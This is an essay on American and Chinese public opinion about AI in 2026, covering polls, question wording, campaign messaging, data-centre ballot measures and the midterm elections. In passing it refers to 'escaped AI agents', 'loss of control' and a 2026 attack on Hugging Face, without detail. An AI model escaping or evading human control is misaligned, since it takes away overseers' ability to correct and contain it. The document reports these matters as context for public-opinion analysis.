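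Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which put it 11th of 16 issues. Voters could give that rating to as many issues as they liked. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues but found that its importance had risen faster than any other's over the past year, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*.

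Several polls that seem to show much more interest in AI actually measure concern or support for a policy. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 68% of adults think the government has done too little to regulate AI. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 39% said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 84% of likely voters agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk that Congress should address.

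| Poll | When and who | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument (Jain) | 29 May–3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Which two issues matter most? | 6% chose AI |
| Gallup, monthly | Latest questionnaire 1–19 July 2026 | Most important problem, in the person's own words | 1% for computers and technology |
| Pew Research Center | Published 8 October 2026; registered voters | How important is each of 16 issues to your vote? | 44% "very important" |
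| Blue Rose (Gizmodo) | Before the midterms | Importance of 39 issues | AI 29th |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026; 1,320 adults | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% "too little" |
| Bentley-Gallup (Gallup) | 2026; adults | Does AI do more harm, more good or equal amounts? | 39% "more harm" |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Agree or disagree: loss of control is a serious risk that Congress should address | 84% agree |

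The 84% figure probably overstates how many people firmly agree. The statement combines a claim about danger with a proposal that Congress deal with it, and respondents heard no argument against either. When the institute, which favours a cautious approach to AI, gave arguments on both sides, a smaller but still large majority, 65%, supported a formal safety review before release.

The alternatives offered matter even more. In the same poll, 63% chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safety measures, so a campaigner could truthfully report either number as support for a ban.

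Small changes in wording also affect answers about extinction. In July 2023, three in four voters told the institute that AI "could eventually" threaten the existence of the human race, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). When The Argument asked whether extinction was likely, 27% said it was. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% of Americans saw a "high risk" of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. These figures can't show whether fear of extinction has risen or fallen, because each poll asked a different question.

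### No disaster in daily life

Jain's explanation is that people see the danger as theoretical until they see its effects in their own lives. The ABC poll fits this explanation, since 57% of Americans called AI bad for society but 50% called it good for them personally. In The Argument's poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

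Ignorance is a less convincing explanation, because most people had heard about AI but prioritized other things. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults conducted from 3 to 8 June, found that 68% had seen news about AI at least weekly in the past month.

Jain compares AI to abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did so. If AI is similar, low attention now does not reliably predict how voters would react to an AI disaster. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Jain, worries that only a crisis will change the public's priorities.

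### Bills, war, jobs and children

The war with Iran and the cost of living also competed with AI for public attention in 2026. The United States had been at war since February, which had pushed up energy prices, and inflation was 3.4% in August. NDTV's *US Midterms* (2026) reports that when Pew asked voters what they most wanted candidates to discuss, 29% named an economic concern without prompting, more than three times the share for any other category. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* (2026) reports that before the election, about eight in ten voters wanted Congress to give high priority to living costs, seven in ten to ending the war, and only four in ten to new AI laws.

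People also worry about AI's nearer effects. In Annenberg's surveys, 69% expected AI to harm privacy over the next ten years, 61% expected harm to children's safety online and 58% to jobs. But Annenberg asked about only 13 areas, which did not include weapons or loss of control. The most popular choice on Verasight's list of policies, at 40%, was a tax on AI companies to pay every American a dividend, but that list also left out safety testing.

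The ABC poll put near and distant dangers on one list. Hacking of secure computer systems came first, with 73% seeing a high risk, compared with 65% for the elimination of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 33% for extinction. So the public isn't indifferent to severe risks in general. A major cyberattack would be severe, and people find it easy to believe in, perhaps because they have already dealt with stolen passwords.

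### Experts, companies and campaign money

Disagreement among experts gives people a reason to wait before worrying. Politicians add to the doubt. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and 24% of Republicans see a high risk of extinction, compared with 40% of Democrats. Such doubt may explain why some people aren't concerned, but it does much less to explain why a quarter of voters in The Argument's poll think extinction is likely and still put other issues first.

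Distrust of AI companies is a similarly limited explanation. In 2023, 82% of voters said they didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI, and in 2026 only 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use it responsibly. When a chief executive warns that his own product could kill everyone, a suspicious listener may take the warning as advertising for the product's power. But *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), which reports a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that distrust also leads to wider calls for government restrictions, because people tend not to think the companies will manage AI responsibly by themselves.

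A warning may draw more public attention when the person giving it gives something up. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and wrote that colleagues believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* (2026) describes loud Democratic demands for regulation that same week. Those demands may not reflect the public's reaction, since politicians follow such news far more closely than most voters do.

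The AI industry's campaign spending came too late to have caused the public's limited attention to AI risk. The industry's main political network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025, when AI had already been prominent in the news for almost three years. Supporters of regulation also spent money. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that the network spent at least $54 million and that Public First, a group that wants stricter rules and gets much of its money from Anthropic, spent over $63 million.

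The industry's money may still have helped keep AI out of some campaigns, since a lobby that expects to lose a public argument has good reason to avoid starting one. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that one of Leading the Future's first advertisements, for a Republican in Texas, praised "promoting American technology investment" without mentioning AI. The two sides' networks largely withdrew after the primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

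Even voters who worry about AI also have little reason to base their vote on it if they think both parties would handle it the same way. In early 2026, the parties' positions on AI were still hard to tell apart. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 24% of Americans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, the highest share for any of eight policy areas.

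### Catastrophic and concrete messages

Campaigners can change what they say about AI, though they can't do much about the Iran war. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (here, the risk that AI ends humanity). In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least persuasive. They therefore had to choose between messages, whereas on a rating scale they could have given every message top marks.

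Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers that they can't connect to their own experience. Parents can more easily imagine a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot than an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through. Internet searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news spread of a teenager's suicide after conversations with ChatGPT.

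The test shows which messages people prefer when they compare them, but not whether the messages lead anyone to sign a petition or change their vote. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the risk to jobs with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The most persuasive theme may therefore not produce the most political action. The test also used only three messages per theme, a small sample of what campaigners could say, and one badly received message pulled down the average for mental health. According to the abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

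The researchers work for groups that want to mobilise the public on AI risk, so they had no obvious motive to find that their most dramatic message fails. Their test came before the incidents of 2026, so messages about escaped AI agents may sound less like science fiction now.

### Two theories of public attention

The political economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in 1972, using the environment as his main example. At first a problem alarms experts while the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event suddenly alarms the public, who are also confident that society can fix the problem quickly. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. They get discouraged or bored, and another issue draws their attention. Public interest settles at a low level, though often higher than before, and the agencies and laws created during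 the alarm usually remain.

Downs thought this happened mainly to problems that harm a minority, result from arrangements that benefit many people, and aren't exciting enough to hold attention for long. AI fits the second condition well. According to *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA* (Walters, 2026), California's budget depends heavily on taxing people who are getting rich from AI, and the legislature's budget analyst has warned of severe shortfalls if the boom ends. Strict rules would look more expensive to Californians if those rules threatened this tax revenue. Americans in the CBS survey also wanted to slow AI down but thought the country had to develop it faster than China, and they may not accept the sacrifices needed to do both.

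The cycle describes a pattern seen in a few American issues, and it can't predict when AI will move from one stage to the next. It also doesn't explain why some dramatic events change policy and others don't. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied that question in *After Disaster* (1997). He defines a "focusing event" as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and officials learn of at about the same time.

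Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event affects policy most when organised groups already have proposals and can use the event to promote them. A community of scientists and engineers did this after earthquakes, but the community for hurricanes was much weaker. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for more than a decade before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, and it passed a law the next year.

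The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face meets most of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event. It was sudden and suggested that something worse could happen, and legislators and companies had proposals ready. But it injured nobody, and most Americans had probably never heard of the company. Two months later, AI still had no category in the results of Gallup's monthly question, which is a rough measure of the public's reaction. Officials reacted much more strongly, with the White House Accord and new plans in California. So far the incidents have been focusing events mainly for people already following AI.

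### China

Surveys usually find that Chinese people are much more optimistic about AI than Americans. Ipsos found in 2024 that 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. In a KPMG study published in February 2023, 86% of Chinese respondents and 49% of Americans were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, according to Axios.

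Some of the optimism is probably real. Sheehan points out that China's GDP per person grew about 25-fold between 1980 and 2020. People lived through constant disruption during those years, but most ended up with better jobs and much more money. They had good reason to expect the same from AI.

The figures on trust are harder to believe, because a question about confidence in the government is also a question about the Party. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) compared direct questions with a method that hides each person's answer. More than 90% of Chinese respondents supported the Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did when their answers were hidden. The KPMG figure could be inflated in the same way. Ipsos's question is less sensitive, but its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole.

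Chinese polls can still show some things fairly well, such as which everyday uses of AI people like, or whether answers to the same question change over time. They are much weaker evidence of how many people oppose a policy. Public attention is even harder to measure without competitive elections, so researchers have to infer it from online discussion, protests and officials' reactions.

Heavy use of AI isn't always a sign of enthusiasm. When an AI agent called OpenClaw became a craze in China in early 2026, the writer Poe Zhao, whom Sheehan quotes, thought it was closer to "grassroots career panic". Young people couldn't find jobs, and the media kept telling them that learning AI tools would get them hired.

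The Party tries to manage this anxiety. In March 2026 *People's Daily*, its main newspaper, published a commentary arguing that AI was not taking people's jobs and recommending lifelong learning. Censors also limit how people can act on their worries. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) found that Chinese censors tolerated much criticism of the government but removed posts that might lead to collective action. A driver could probably complain online about robotaxis, but would have much more trouble organising a strike against them.

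China also has few independent campaigns that could turn private worry into political pressure. Organisations need official approval to register, and no group can buy advertisements against a politician who ignores AI risk. Chinese researchers and companies do warn about the risk, but mostly to officials and each other.

Public anger can still reach the leadership. Officials also learn from the censorship system what people are upset about, and Sheehan finds that collective action over economic harm gets their attention. The outcry over robotaxis in Wuhan made officials take job losses more seriously. It grew after one of the cars hit a pedestrian, although the person had been jaywalking and wasn't badly hurt. The episode worked much like one of Birkland's focusing events, though it involved no election or disaster. But the outcry was about jobs, and there is no comparable sign of public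 pressure over loss of control or biological weapons.

### Data centres and the midterms

Americans were able to act more directly in November 2026, when they approved 40 of 41 local ballot measures limiting data centres, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Twenty-one of these were in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), and they ranged from bans to zoning and approval requirements. The institute favours light regulation, but it is right that 40 victories in a few states are not a national vote on AI.

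Even before the Hugging Face attack became public, opposition to data centres had grown much faster than demand for AI regulation. Annenberg surveyed mostly the same people twice, and the share opposing new data centres in their area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Opposition rose 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats, so the increase wasn't just Democrats turning against something Trump supports. Over the same months, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65% to 68%, which is within the survey's margin of error.

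People gave mostly local reasons for opposing data centres. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, described in The Conversation, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risk, said in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin, 2026) that data centres may also stand for fears that are harder to vote on, such as job losses, energy prices and the power of big technology companies. None of these concerns is a severe risk in the sense used here.

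In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Walters describes the same result as being about "AI and data centers", so it is unclear how much attention AI itself received. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a similar share in its own exit poll, but adds that data centres were not the most crucial issue. Both results are compatible with The Argument's 6%, since a voter can have several major reasons for a choice but only two top issues.

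Democrats made AI a campaign issue, spending more than $100 million, according to Walters, on advertisements that accused Republicans of being too accommodating to AI companies. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott, who had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development" and then, as opposition grew, said it would stop issuing permits for data centres. But Democrats won almost everywhere amid an unpopular war and high prices, so it is hard to say how much AI contributed. An analysis in The Conversation found that people who opposed data centres were more likely to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party and ideology. Some of that correlation may come from voters who adopted their candidate's view of data centres instead of choosing the candidate because of it.

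Candidates who favour strict AI rules had mixed results. Of the 17 that Public First backed for Congress, 10 won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's repealed law. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, though many of the winners were in safe seats. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary in June after the industry spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him.

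Americans now pay moderate attention to AI as a whole and a lot to data centres, but their attention to severe risk still looks limited. In October, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). These answers express concern, but voters have yet to show that they would choose a candidate because of it.

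### Which risks attention favours

Public attention changes rules fastest where people can see the danger and a local government can act on it. Voters restricted data centres in dozens of places on a single day. Rules on children's safety have also changed quickly, with new chatbot laws in California and New York in the autumn of 2026. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts that bipartisan measures, such as children's online safety and chip export controls, will have the best chance of passing in the new Congress.

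Rules on severe risk have depended less on voters. California and New York passed their frontier AI laws in 2025, when few people ranked AI among their top issues. Specialists and sympathetic legislators can get a law passed without much public attention. But the affected companies follow the drafting closely, and both states ended up with weaker laws than their legislatures had first approved. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that organised interests largely decide the outcome when the public isn't paying attention.

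Attention to nearer problems, such as new data centres, could help with severe risk if politicians addressed both together. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57% would rather have no new data centres nearby than accept them with no rules on AI. When the data centres came with binding rules on AI, including safety requirements and help for workers, 47% accepted them and 38% refused. A governor could offer voters that bargain. A local ban without such rules mostly moves the building elsewhere, and although it may slightly slow the supply of computing power, it doesn't make a model harder to misuse.

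Gavin Newsom may be the best example of a politician following the public. He has long been close to the technology industry and was reluctant to regulate it, and he is now a likely candidate for president. In early December, soon after the state published its recommendations for stricter rules, he said he was willing to call a special session of the legislature to pass new ones. He had already begun moving in this direction because of the summer's incidents, so the elections don't fully explain his shift.

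In Washington, the new majority can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's signature. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards and independent audits before release. Both would require a law, which would probably need some Republican support. Republican legislators will feel less pressure from their voters, since 34% of people supporting Republican candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 54% of those supporting Democrats.
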